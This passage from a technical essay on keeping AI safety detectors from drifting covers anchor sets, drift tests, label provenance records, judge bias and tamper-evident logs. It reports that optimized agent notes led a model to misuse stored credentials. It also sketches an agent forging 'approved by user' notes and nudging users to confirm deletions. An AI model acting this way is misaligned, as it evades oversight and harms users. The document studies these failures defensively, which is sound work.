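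Behaviour can also get worse while the safety text stays the same. In three further runs, the researchers used GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, and scored it only on task success. All three final versions kept the credential rules word for word, but two turned the notes into instructions to log in with the stored passwords. The weaker model misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs with those two versions, compared with none of 80 with the original. With so few runs and incidents, these results illustrate the problem but don't establish how often it happens.

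### From edited prompts to retrained detectors

If approval for deployment depends on reducing interruptions and the test contains few violations, developers can replace a strict detector with a looser one because it really does interrupt less often. Collecting more ordinary sessions makes even a small reduction in interruptions statistically significant, but adds almost no information about missed violations. A useful test needs more independently labelled violations.

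Other parts of the study apply less well to detector retraining. Retraining changes scores across thousands of cases, so there is no short list of safeguards to remove one at a time, and no deleted rule that someone can later restore from an old file. The agent's model stayed fixed in the study, whereas a policy trained against a detector adapts to each new version. The study used a program to check for harm by looking at what the agent had done, but a detector's gate usually relies on human or model labels, which the same pressure to deploy can change. The loops were also built to put safeguards at risk, so they do not show how often developers lose safeguards in practice.

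A detector team may be better placed in one respect, because it can measure misses directly. In a version of OpsSim where each trap had only one safeguard, the gate with 120 extra harm runs rejected all 23 safeguard deletions that the simplest gate accepted. But the extra runs worked because each deletion caused visible harm. If automatic backups restore every folder that the coding agent wrongly deletes, a looser consent detector will appear harmless until somebody turns the backups off.

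## Can a frozen set of labelled examples show that the boundary has moved?

A team can check whether a detector has become looser, without waiting for visible harm, by rescoring an *anchor set* with every version. An anchor set is a fixed collection of items with frozen labels that developers keep out of training. For the consent detector, it might hold 200 recorded deletions, each with the user's messages and an independent label. Because the items stay the same, any difference in scores between versions comes from the detector rather than from new behaviour in the cases being scored. If deleting the raw measurements scored 0.90 under the original detector and scores 0.48 under the latest one, the detector has changed.

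The comparison should be with the original version, because each step of a gradual drift can be too small to notice, as the earlier example of a constant bias showed.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of cases and a fresh one. It measures change as the share of cases on which consecutive versions choose different outcomes, and notes that a change may be an improvement. Frozen labels help show whether it is, because each changed outcome moves either towards the label or away from it.

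### Did the agent change, or the detector?

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors to distinguish a worse product from a stricter judge in everyday monitoring. A company has a model judge score its product's outputs and alerts a team when the scores fall. But the judge is often a hosted model that its provider can update without notice, so scores can also fall because the judge has changed. Li runs two tests side by side. The main test tracks the judge's scores on the product's new outputs, and the anchor test tracks its scores on the anchors.

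Before monitoring starts, people give each anchor $a$ a score $h(a)$ between 0 and 1. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly drawn anchor and gives it $y(a)$. The *gap statistic* is the difference, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{y(a) - h(a) + 1}{2}$$

A value of 0.5 means the judge agrees with the human label. The baseline $q_0$ is the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. It need not be 0.5, since the test is for change, not disagreement with the human labels.

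The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies the wealth by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The test chooses $\lambda$ using earlier anchors only, and caps it so that wealth never becomes negative. This bet gains when the judge's scores fall. A second bet with the opposite sign gains when they rise.

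If the judge has not changed, $g$ averages $q_0$, so $e$ averages 1 and wealth does not grow on average. By a 1939 result of Jean Ville, the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, so the team can check the wealth after every item and stop at any time. With two bets for each of $R$ scoring criteria, Li raises the alarm when any bet's wealth reaches $2R/\alpha$, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most $\alpha$.

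Suppose every anchor is an unconsented deletion labelled 1, and the original consent detector scored them 0.8 on average, so $q_0 = 0.4$. A retrained version scores them 0.6 on average, so $g$ averages 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, each anchor multiplies the wealth by about 1.1. For one criterion and $\alpha = 0.1$, the alarm level is 20, which the wealth reaches after about 32 anchors if the scores vary little.

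A stricter judge also lowers the scores in the main test, which may raise its alarm before the anchor test has enough evidence. Li therefore adds a *guard window* of $W$ items, during which the anchor test can still catch up. There are three possible verdicts:

- **None:** neither test raises an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor test raises an alarm, either alone or no later than $W$ items after the main test.
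- **System:** the main test raises an alarm, and the anchor test does not do so within the window.

If the product and the judge both change, the verdict is still "judge", because a changed judge makes the main test's evidence unreliable.

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 assistant responses, with a change after the first 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five responses, and $W$ was 300. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge and scored slightly more leniently, the method returned "judge" in 60 of 60 runs. Another comparison in the paper reports 97% detection, probably because two of the alarms came before the change. When Li instead gave the original judge a stricter prompt, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. On a second dataset, of summaries, it detected the version change in 50 of 60 runs and correctly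 attributed the effect of the stricter prompt to the judge in all 120.

A common alternative is to rerun an ordinary z-test on the most recent anchor scores whenever a new one arrives. At the usual 5% level, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the response streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting test. The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single test, so repeating the test hundreds of times makes at least one false alarm much more likely.

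The betting test needs many anchors to work. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 responses, it detected the version change in only 7% of runs. With the same 50 anchors, a simulated harsher judge and a shorter guard window, the change was attributed to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

Li also points out that the main test reacts only to falling quality. A more lenient judge cannot set it off, so the version change could hardly have been mistaken for a change in the product. Similarly, when a safety detector drifts in the policy's favour, recorded violations fall and the dashboard improves, so the anchor test may be the only one to raise an alarm. The team then has to investigate while every other figure looks good.

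### Changes of origin, order and resolution

Developers who retrain a detector already know that it has changed, and they can run both versions on every anchor before release. What they need to know is how it changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, model a judge's score for item $x$ as

$$s(x) = f\bigl(w \cdot z(x) + b\bigr)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the item's qualities as the judge assesses them, $w$ holds the weight of each quality, $b$ is an offset, and $f$ is an increasing function that turns the result into a score. Replacing the judge can change any of these, and each change needs a different repair:

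| Change | Sign in the anchor scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Origin ($b$) | Scores move up or down together and keep their order | Recalibrate the scores |
| Order ($w$) | Some items swap places | Rescore the items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Resolution ($f$) | Most items get the same score | Withhold the new judge |

Zhang and Yang compared three open-weight judges with their replacements on machine learning research proposals, using 48 anchors and a wider pool of 220 to 300 proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations on both sets, which is mainly a uniform shift in scores. Gemma 4 ranked the proposals differently from Gemma 3. It was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the pool and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third, so the average shift was only 0.11. Mistral Small 3.2 distinguished less between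 proposals and gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one.

Retraining a consent detector on labels that accept vague approvals would mostly change how the detector ranks examples. Recalibration cannot restore the original ranking, and the average score may barely change.

Zhang and Yang recalibrate the old scores to match the new judge, which is reasonable for a team that has decided to trust the new judge. Even where recalibration works, a safety team should instead fit the new scores to the frozen labels. Otherwise, it would adjust its old records to agree with a detector that may have drifted.

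Their proposed audit takes about 200 calls to the judges and asks three questions before the new judge goes into use:

1. Does the new judge give more than half of the items the same score, or separate sound items from flawed ones by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, do not deploy it.
2. Do the two versions agree on the ranking less than either version agrees with itself on a second run? If so, rescore or keep the old version.
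3. Do the versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions? If so, recalibrate.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing the results for the open-weight judges, then applied them unchanged to two further replacements. In both cases they concluded that the new judge was usable after recalibration. But the second question seems very strict. All three open-weight replacements fail it, and so does the later change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, the rank correlation between those two versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 for each version with itself.

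The anchors also gave the wrong size for some shifts. Gemma 4 looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, almost three times its shift on the wider pool. GPT-5.5 shifted by 0.45 on the anchors but by 0.73 on the pool. The two GPT versions gave different accept-or-reject decisions on 12.5% of the anchors but on 33% of the pool. Anchors can therefore show that a detector has moved, but to find out how many live decisions will change, a team has to run both versions on a large sample of current cases.

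### How many anchors does a small shift need?

If two versions score the same $n$ anchors, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of $\delta$ when

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item changes. Scoring the same items twice helps because the large differences between items cancel out.

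*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives realistic values. Twelve models graded essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and five version changes moved the average grade by 19 to 133 points. The standard deviation of the change per essay was 47 to 104 points. Rescoring 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The 19-point shift needed about 100 essays for near-certain detection. For that shift, with a $\sigma$ of 47, the formula gives 48 essays for an 80% chance of detection and, with 2.33 in place of 0.84, about 113 for a 99% chance.

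Suppose retraining lowers the consent detector's scores for vague approvals by 0.05 on average, with a $\sigma$ of 0.2. Detecting this takes $(2.8 \times 0.2/0.05)^2 \approx 126$ anchors, all of them vague approvals. If only a tenth of the anchors are vague approvals and the other scores do not move, the average change over the whole set is 0.005. With the same $\sigma$, the team would then need about 12,500 anchors to detect the shift.

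Li's anchor test has this weakness too, because it pools all topics. Testing every topic separately would leave fewer anchors for each test and raise the alarm level. A team could instead keep the pooled test and add one for the exploit it fears most. With a single criterion, this would raise the alarm level only from 20 to 40.

If the detector always gives the same verdict on the same input, one anchor whose verdict flips from right to wrong is a definite error, and no significance test is needed. But the anchor set has to contain such a case. If retraining flips 2% of vague approvals, a random sample of 149 vague approvals has a 95% chance of including at least one flipped case.

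Closely matched pairs make each anchor more informative. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues edited only the offending part of unsafe images, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Two consent anchors could be transcripts that differ only in whether the user named the folder. The correct verdicts differ, so a detector that gives both the same one is not taking the user's consent into account.

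### Did the definition change, or the detector?

Anchor labels follow a written definition, which a team may have good reasons to revise. If the team then relabels the anchors and discards the old labels, nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the new detector or from the new definition. The team can avoid this by storing the definition's exact text with every detector version and labelling the anchors under both the old and the new text.

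The earlier laundering example, in which a looser labelling guide cut the number of unconsented deletions from 100 to 60, shows what this reveals. Each cell gives the share of unconsented deletions that the detector missed:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 30 of 100 (30%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| New detector | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

The new result, in the top right cell, is that the old detector also scores 17% under the new definition without any retraining. The new text alone is therefore enough to produce the reported fall from 30% to 17%.

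How much of the 13-point fall is attributed to each cause depends on which change is counted first. If the text changes first, it accounts for all 13 points and retraining for none. If the detector changes first, retraining adds 20 points and the new text then removes 33. Publishing all four cells avoids having to choose an order.

Labelling the same items under several definitions is practical. Piao and colleagues had people label 62 pairs of images under five definitions of "unsafe". The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive definition to 59% under the strictest.

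Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, had language models label business texts. Changing the wording of a concept, the phrasing of the prompt or the model moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. An entry such as "deletion without consent, version 3" is therefore not enough. A team would have to store the full prompt, any worked examples, the model version and the threshold.

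The old detector also has to remain usable, which is hard to guarantee with a hosted model. A routine check on 12 fixed essays revealed that one provider had withdrawn a judge in the middle of Sunkavalli's study. Saved scores still allow comparisons on the old anchors, but nobody can score new anchors with a withdrawn detector.

### Detectors that take the definition as input

Many guardrails (models that screen requests or responses) receive the definition in their prompt. This should make versioning easier, because a team can give the same model both versions of the definition and compare the verdicts. But the comparison is useful only if the model follows the definition it receives.

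Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) found in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* that guardrails often fail to apply definitions unlike those they were trained on. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. ShieldGemma-2B scored 0.84 under a definition like the one used in its training and 0.65 under an unfamiliar one for financial services. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.81 on the financial task. Guardrail training had apparently taught the model one set of rules and made it worse at applying others. In an extreme case, an image model that Piao and colleagues fine-tuned under their most permissive definition called every image safe whichever definition they gave it.

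Training on many versions of the definition helps. Liu and colleagues removed risk categories at random, or rewrote a definition to cover a previously allowed request and changed the label to match. On the financial task, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.71 after ordinary guardrail training. A two-billion-parameter model reached 0.80, compared with 0.75, but this was no better than its score before any guardrail training. None of the edits turned a forbidden request into an allowed one, so the models were not trained to follow a relaxed definition.

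Anchors can test whether a detector's verdicts depend on its written definition. In the laundering example, the two versions of the definition differ on 40 of the deletions, so a detector that applies the definition should change its verdict on those 40, and no others, when the definition changes. If it allows all 40 under both versions, restoring the stricter wording would not move the boundary back.

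### Frozen sets as an acceptance gate

Some systems release a new version only if it passes a check on a frozen set. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company FlowX.AI in which a document classifier retrains on a model judge's labels. The system blocks a new version if it loses F1 on classes that the user has marked as critical, or if it does worse on a small set of examples that is never used in training.

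Răduță and colleagues tested the gate on news articles by mislabelling 60% of the training examples in the critical class. F1 for that class fell from 0.609 to 0.345, and the gate blocked the new version. The gate can therefore stop a severe labelling fault, but drift in a policy's favour is likely to be much smaller and confined to certain cases. They also acknowledge that they did not test the frozen set while the incoming documents were changing.

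F1 is also a poor criterion for a safety gate because fewer false alarms can make up for more missed violations. Suppose the old detector catches 70 of 100 violations and raises 18 false alarms, while the new one catches 65 and raises five:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 70}{2 \times 70 + 18 + 30} \approx 0.745 \qquad\qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 65}{2 \times 65 + 5 + 35} \approx 0.765$$

The gate would accept the new detector even though it misses five more violations. A separate limit on misses would prevent this.

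### Exploits that are newer than the anchors

The agent cannot influence the anchors because they are frozen, but this also means they contain no examples of what it has learned since. Suppose it starts passing deletions to a second agent with a note that reads "approved by user". Anchors built before then would not include this case, so every detector version could score perfectly on them while the new exploit spreads.

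The natural response is to add *exploit-specific anchors* whenever someone finds a new exploit. These should include the original cases, variations on them, and honest sessions that look similar, all independently labelled. For the second agent, an honest session would be one where the user had approved the deletion and the note recorded the approval correctly. Without such sessions, a detector could pass by blocking every deletion that arrives with a note.

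Each batch needs its own date and results, because adding the new anchors to the old average would make it jump even if the detector had not changed. The team can also run earlier detector versions on the new batch. If all of them allow the exploit, none of them covered it. If version 3 blocks it and version 4 allows it, the team can look for the cause in the labels added between the two.

Developers will probably train on the reported exploit, and such repairs tend to work mainly on similar cases. Some of the new anchors, preferably those least similar to the exploit, should therefore be withheld from the developers.

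### What repeated use gives away

Anchors can influence the detector even when they are kept out of the training data. If developers try twenty versions and release the one with the best anchor score, they have selected for whatever suits those particular anchors. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why ordinary statistics no longer apply. A test result is trustworthy when the model does not depend on the test set, but once developers have seen the first result, their next choices depend on that set.

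One of their remedies is to limit how much each answer reveals. If all the feedback so far fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible feedback histories, and the set only has to be large enough to cover all of them. Suppose a team wants to measure a detector's error rate to within $\varepsilon = 0.05$, with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$). For a single detector, a standard bound asks for

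$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 740$$

anchors. If the team tests ten versions in turn and learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, there are at most $2^{10}$ histories, and the requirement becomes

$$n = \frac{\ln(2 \times 2^{10}/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 2{,}100$$

Drawing a new set for every version takes many more labelled examples. According to *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019), $T$ versions then need $T\ln(2T/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ examples in total, or about 12,000 for ten versions.

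Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the training data with the same result on held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the developer gets an answer with random noise added. The number of results a developer can check this way grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of times the procedure detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. Like the calculation above, this guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the held-out ones, so it does not protect against a new exploit.

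Real leakage may be milder than these worst cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which applies pass-or-fail feedback to self-improving agents, notes that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting than theory predicts. Very small sets are still unreliable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that final scores on a reused set of 16 items were 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points for a set of 256. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), agents gained 24 points on 20 reused examples but did not gain as much on a separate test set. These studies changed agents' prompts and notes instead of retraining detectors, but the selection works the same way.

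*Sealed anchors* reduce the leakage because developers never see the items and receive only a summary. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a single pass rate on its sealed cases and hides which ones failed. In its largest test, with 19 sealed cases, the pass rate rose by 10.5 points while the rate on the visible cases rose by 11.1, which suggests that the improvement was real. According to the paper, the other tests, with four to eight sealed cases, could reveal little beyond gross failure. A pass rate still leaks some information, since with 19 cases it can take 20 different values.

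Keeping the examples secret makes repairs harder, because developers can't study failures they can't see. A team could use an open set to find faults and a sealed set to decide whether to release the detector. With *rotating anchors*, it would regularly move some sealed items to the open set and replace them with new ones. Running the same detector version on the outgoing and incoming items shows how much of any jump in the results comes from the change of items.

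### Ageing labels and frozen mistakes

Anchors become less representative as agents get new tools and users change how they phrase requests. Wang says this is why Compass keeps adjusting the weights of its example sentences in response to user reports. Li instead recommends relabelling the anchors under the current standard from time to time.

A refresh also makes laundering easy, because the old standard disappears when someone writes the new one. Retired anchors should therefore keep their old labels and stay in use as a second check, which takes only a few hundred detector calls per version. If new versions do well on the fresh anchors but steadily worse on the retired ones, the team has to explain which change in the definition justifies the difference.

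Frozen labels can also be wrong from the start. Sunkavalli's human grades came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the dataset has no information about who graded them. If a reviewer wrongly labelled the deletion of the measurements as consented to, a retrained detector that correctly blocks the deletion will appear to have got worse, and a strict gate will reject the detector. Li's test measures movement away from the original judge's average gap, so it also raises an alarm when a judge that used to disagree with correct labels starts to agree with them. After an alarm, the team has to check whether the scores moved towards the labels or away from them, and whether the labels are right.

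Mistakes in the labels need correcting, but the way a team looks for them can introduce bias. If it rereads only the anchors that the new detector fails, every label it changes will make the detector look better. Rereading an equal number that the detector passes, without showing reviewers which are which, can also reveal mistakes in the detector's favour.

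## What must be recorded about where each label came from?

Anchor scores can show that the consent detector has begun to allow the deletion of the raw measurements, but not which training labels caused the change. To trace the cause, a team needs a *provenance record* for every label, covering where the item and its label came from, who or what changed them, and why. The team has to write the record when the label is added or changed, because a reviewer who relabelled hundreds of deletions in March is unlikely to remember in June who asked for it.

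### One record, field by field

Suppose the detector blocked the deletion of the measurements, a reviewer asked the user and labelled it "unconsented", and another reviewer later changed the label. The record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What produced the item | Coding agent, version 7, trained against detector version 3 |
| Why it was selected | An engineer contested the block |
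| Who or what labelled it | Reviewer 14, a person |
| Definition applied | "Deletion without consent", version 3 |
| What the labeller saw | The user's messages, the command and the detector's score of 0.90; no contact with the user |
| Current label | Consented |
| Earlier labels | Unconsented: reviewer 6, definition version 2, after asking the user |
| Reason for the change | "A general request to clean up covers files the task does not use" |
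| Who requested it | Product team, during a launch review |

Without the record, the training set would contain only a transcript and the word "consented". The record shows that the new label is based on a looser definition and less evidence than the old one, and that the request came from people with a launch deadline. This doesn't prove the label wrong, but it is a good reason to ask the user again.

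The selection field must show whether a case was drawn at random or came from a complaint, an incident report or a borderline score. It should also include the probability of selecting each case, if the team knows it, because weighting can't correct for uneven selection without it. The reason field should show whether the reviewer learned something new about the case, read the definition differently or fixed a slip. Any new fact needs to be checked against the session. If the reviewer read the definition differently, the change affects every similar case.

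*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) asks auditors to identify the data source, collection conditions, labelling process, dataset versions and any synthetic data. A team could identify all of these for the whole dataset and still not know that one department had requested hundreds of the changes. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), about safety models in drug discovery, adds *exclusion provenance*, an account of why observations are missing. For the consent detector, this would cover allowed deletions that nobody sampled and cases that reviewers skipped as too hard. If most of the skipped cases are vague approvals, the remaining labels will make the concept look clearer than it is.

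### Why "human-labelled" is not enough

A dataset could accurately describe the label above as "human-labelled", but that covers only who gave the verdict. A label's independence also depends on where the item came from and how it was chosen. Here the agent produced the item, an engineer chose it, and the reviewer relied on a transcript containing the remark that the agent had stretched.

If a reviewer instead asks the user about a randomly drawn deletion, the selection and the verdict are independent of the agent, although the agent still produced the item. Items the agent had no part in would have to come from outside testers or another tool. The team needs both kinds, because outside items may not contain the agent's latest exploit.

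The field for what the labeller saw can also be used to measure how much reviewers rely on the old detector. Suppose the labelling tool hides the detector's score for a random half of the vague approvals. If reviewers call 60% of them unconsented without the score and 45% with it, the displayed scores account for the 15-point difference. This comparison would be impossible if the record contained only the reviewer's name.

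### Keeping a detector's own verdicts out of its labels

Once records show who or what gave each label, a team can restrict which labels enter training. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that learn tasks, such as inserting a USB plug, under human supervision. A classifier determines from camera images whether the robot has succeeded, and its output supplies the reward. Changes in lighting cause classifier errors, so the system retrains the classifier while the robot is learning.

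If the classifier learned from its own verdicts, one false success could teach it to accept similar images, and the robot would earn rewards for producing more of them. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues use *label-source isolation*, which counts an image as a success in training only if a person explicitly confirmed it. Every other image counts as a provisional failure, even if the classifier's verdict has just triggered a reward. A new version must also exceed 92% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on held-out images. The deployed classifier then moves only a tenth of the way towards the new version, and rewards already stored do not change.

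In a candy-pushing task where the scene changed twice, the retrained classifier's agreement with people's confirmations started near 95% and ended at about 96%, while that of a classifier that was never retrained fell to about 46%. On a harder task, putting away a medicine box, the retrained classifier's agreement dropped to about 65% after one change and recovered to 91%. Under altered lighting, the full system completed 93% of candy-pushing trials, compared with 70% without the classifier updates.

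Zhang and colleagues are careful about what this establishes. Nobody labelled actual success independently, so the agreement figures measure only how well the classifier matches the confirmations. The images used for measurement came from the same growing collection as the training images, and each curve represents a single run. Isolation also leaves a selection bias. If $q(x)$ is the probability that someone confirms a real success in situation $x$, then

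$$P(\text{confirmed} \mid x) = q(x)\,P(\text{success} \mid x)$$

When $q$ varies, the classifier may not even rank situations correctly. Suppose a consent detector accepts only users' confirmations as evidence of consent. Users consented to 90% of routine clean-ups but confirm only 20% of the ones they consented to, so 18% of all routine clean-ups are confirmed. They consented to 40% of deletions based on vague approvals but confirm 60% of those, perhaps because the agent ends such sessions by asking "All tidy now?", so 24% of all such deletions are confirmed. The detector would then see more evidence of consent for the deletions, even though users consented to them less often. Isolation prevents the detector from training on its own judgements, but the agent can still influence when users confirm.

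A consent detector should not copy the robot rule exactly. On the same figures, if every unconfirmed case counted as a violation, 82% of routine clean-ups would carry that label and the detector would block them all. The rule suits the robot because most unconfirmed images of it do show an unfinished task, but most unconfirmed clean-ups are fine. Unconfirmed clean-ups could instead be left unlabelled, and the detector's own approval would still never count as evidence of consent.

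### When the judge is related to the policy

If a model judge gave the label, the record should state the judge's name, its version and how it is related to the policy. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge can be biased towards a model that learned from data produced by the judge itself or by a related model. This bias is called preference leakage.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other on two chat benchmarks. For a student whose own teacher gives it a share $w$ of wins and whose rival's teacher gives it a share $v$, the excess is

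$$\frac{w - \bar w}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \frac{w+v}{2}$$

The leakage score averages this over the two students in a pair. If the students win equally often overall, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher gives its own student about 62% of the wins. For students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score depended on how the judge was related to the model that produced the training data:

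| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The judge's answers trained a model whose answers trained the student | 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

Relatedness did not always matter, since the score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Both pairs with high scores included Gemini, but the score compares two judges, so it can't be used to tell which one is favouring its student. The score also depended on how the student learned, falling to 5.2% when the student learned from the large models' preferences between answers instead of copying their answers.

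Asking a judge whether an answer came from its own student would not help much, because the judges recognised their own students' answers no better than chance. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits roughly halved the leakage for one pair. In a separate test against human labels, telling a GPT-4 judge about the bias did not help, but adjusting its verdicts with a held-out set cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

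These were 2024 models judging chat answers. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics, so a judge checking whether a user named a folder may be fairly safe, though vague approvals require more judgement. A developer whose agent and judge share a base model should record this and test the judge on independent labels before using its verdicts for training.

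### Refitting the detector without one source

Complete records let developers repeat the last training run with one source of labels removed, or with one team's changes undone, and see how the detector's decision boundary moves.

Suppose the training data include 1,000 deletions based on vague approvals:

- 200 come from other tools, and reviewers labelled 150 of them unconsented.
- 300 are random draws from the agent's sessions, with 180 labelled unconsented.
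- 500 are contested blocks from the agent's sessions, all originally labelled unconsented. The support team changed 50 of these labels after asking users, and the product team changed 350 after reading transcripts, which left 100.

As in earlier examples, the detector cannot tell these deletions apart, so it gives each one a score equal to the share labelled unconsented. Its blocking threshold is 0.5.

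| Training labels | Unconsented | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All current labels | 430 of 1,000 | 0.43 | Allow |
| Without the agent's items | 150 of 200 | 0.75 | Block |
| Without contested blocks | 330 of 500 | 0.66 | Block |
| Support team's changes undone | 480 of 1,000 | 0.48 | Allow |
| Product team's changes undone | 780 of 1,000 | 0.78 | Block |

Removing 500 labels at random would leave the score near 0.43, so the result without contested blocks is not due to the smaller training set. The last two rows show that most of the movement comes from the product team. With a real detector, training runs also vary by chance, so developers should repeat each refit several times and compare it with refits that drop the same number of labels at random.

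A refit measures a source's influence but doesn't show whether its labels were right. The product team's 350 changes might all have corrected false alarms. To find out, someone asks the users behind 50 randomly chosen changes and learns that 20 had consented, so the other 30 changes were wrong. If that share holds for all 350, about 210 were wrong, and restoring those labels gives a score of 0.64. The sample is small, but the exact share doesn't matter, because 70 wrong changes would be enough to restore the block.

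Looking only at verdicts can hide a cause shared between sources. If two teams had each changed 300 of the 1,000 labels, leaving 150 marked unconsented, undoing either team's changes would raise the score to 0.45, and the detector would still allow every deletion. Undoing both would raise it to 0.75. Developers should therefore compare scores as well as verdicts, and test undoing the changes from several sources together.

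These refits are for diagnosis, and the team shouldn't release them, because a detector trained without the agent's items has learned nothing from the agent's newest behaviour, and one trained without contested blocks repeats false alarms that users correctly reported.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

Refits can mislead if someone has quietly rewritten the records. In an *append-only* log, nobody edits an old entry. A correction is a new entry that refers to the old one, so reviewer 6's original verdict stays readable.

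A *hash chain* makes later tampering detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. The fingerprint of each entry covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\ \text{record}_t)$$

An auditor recomputes the chain from the beginning. If someone has altered entry 40, its stored fingerprint no longer matches the recomputed one. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) tested this on a log of four records and detected a change to the first. According to the paper, a chain reveals changed, inserted and reordered entries, but it reveals the removal of the most recent ones only if someone has stored a fingerprint elsewhere. A person with full control of the log could also rewrite an entry and recompute every fingerprint from that entry onward.

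It therefore matters where the outside copy is kept. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, saves the chain's length and latest fingerprint in a separate file on the same machine. The paper acknowledges that this is no substitute for a remote copy, since anyone who controls the machine could replace both the chain and the file. A detector team could instead send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. Digital signatures add evidence of who approved an entry, or at least of whose key was used. The training platform in *AIBoMGen* (2026) automatically generates signed records of model training, which leaves less room for error than filling them in by hand.

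All this proves only that the entries have not changed since the auditor received the fingerprint, not that they were true. If reviewer 6 never contacted the user, the entry "after asking the user" would still have a valid fingerprint. An auditor also can't detect an unlogged label change from the chain alone, but could by comparing the training data with the log. To test whether entries are true, an auditor has to pick some at random and check them, for instance by asking users whether anyone contacted them.

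### What outsiders can trace

People outside the company often can't even tell which system a published safety result describes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 met the audit's full chain-of-custody criterion. The documents did not consistently identify the version evaluated, the version being served, and the changes in behaviour that would trigger a new evaluation.

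*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found similar gaps at nine developers. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one that had been evaluated. None tied its content policy to a particular model version either. For a safety detector, that would be like publishing a miss rate without saying which definition of "consent" applied. Abraham and Bucknall count an undisclosed change to a safety classifier as a silent update even when the main model stays the same.

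Better tracing is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can later check that nothing has changed. Both studies relied on public information from companies, which may keep better records internally. Neither study examined where training labels came from, which is harder to disclose because the records contain users' sessions. *Beyond survivorship bias* suggests confidential reviews and independent audits for a similar problem with commercial secrets, and these would also suit label records.

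### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers some of this for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* currently requires developers to manage the origin of their data and preparation steps such as annotation and labelling. They must also examine the data for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". *Article 15* is even more relevant to drift because it requires systems that continue to learn after release to be designed to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

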